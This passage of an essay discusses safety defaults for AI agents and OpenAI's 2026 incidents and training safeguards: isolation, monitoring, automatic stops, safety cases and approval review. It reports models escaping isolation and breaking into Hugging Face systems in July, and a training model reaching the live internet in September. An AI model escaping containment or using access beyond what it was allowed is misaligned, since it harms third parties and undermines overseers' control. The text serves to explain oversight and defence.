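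Both defaults can prevent harm that the agent does not foresee. But isolation works only if the boundary is closed, and approvals work only if the dangerous action is on the list and the person recognises the danger. Approvals also take time. If 10,000 agents each asked for one approval an hour, and each answer took a person ten seconds, answering them would take about 28 hours of work every hour.

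A third default is to let the agent stop. *Designing for Doubt* argues for agents that decline to act when they are unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested agents that could quit, using harmless requests that left out important details. This is Liaw and Plaut's abstention, except that the agent has to notice its own doubt.

These defaults teach an agent little about the system it will eventually work on. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes first adding tool failures and uncertainty to the simulator, then connecting the agent to test copies of real applications, and finally letting it do limited real work under monitoring, with human approval for consequential actions. These stages follow the same order as expansion from a safe seed, but nobody has proved how large each step can safely be.

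### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the live internet during a search task that should have used only a stored copy of the web, and it sent questions to a public chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

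OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the training was safe. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports the company's explanation that this case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, and this assumption was correct.

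In this run, the rule that the model should stay offline was in place before the incident. OpenAI learned from the incident that there was a gap in how it enforced the rule. Most of the stricter requirements came later, and some of them stem from a more serious incident in July.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | During a security evaluation, OpenAI models get out of their isolation and break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
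| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks |
| 20 September | A model in training reaches the live internet, and the pause begins |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases in training |
| 1 October | The pause ends |
| 23 October | The press reports that OpenAI will keep frontier models offline during training |
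| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its safeguards for training, staff use and release |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI adopted a general ban on internet access after a series of incidents. The wording suggests that some earlier training had been allowed online.

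OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the fullest account. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's own values to prevent harm. Several barriers now separate training from the internet, including two independent ones added after September. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people need time to decide to give that order, so the automatic stop matters more for a case like September's.

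A model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside isolation, and another before its release. Staff who use OpenAI's programming assistant must normally also use Auto-Review, a program that evaluates actions that may be risky and sends them back to the user. This approval rule saves people from judging every step.

OpenAI thus tightened its safeguards partly by learning from actual harm. It rebuilt its research systems after the July break-in to another company's systems. September's incident was closer to a near miss, and OpenAI now investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it did harm. It also has its strongest models try to get past the isolation, to find gaps before a model in training does. These tests can reveal only the gaps that the testing models can find, and the next model in training may be more capable.
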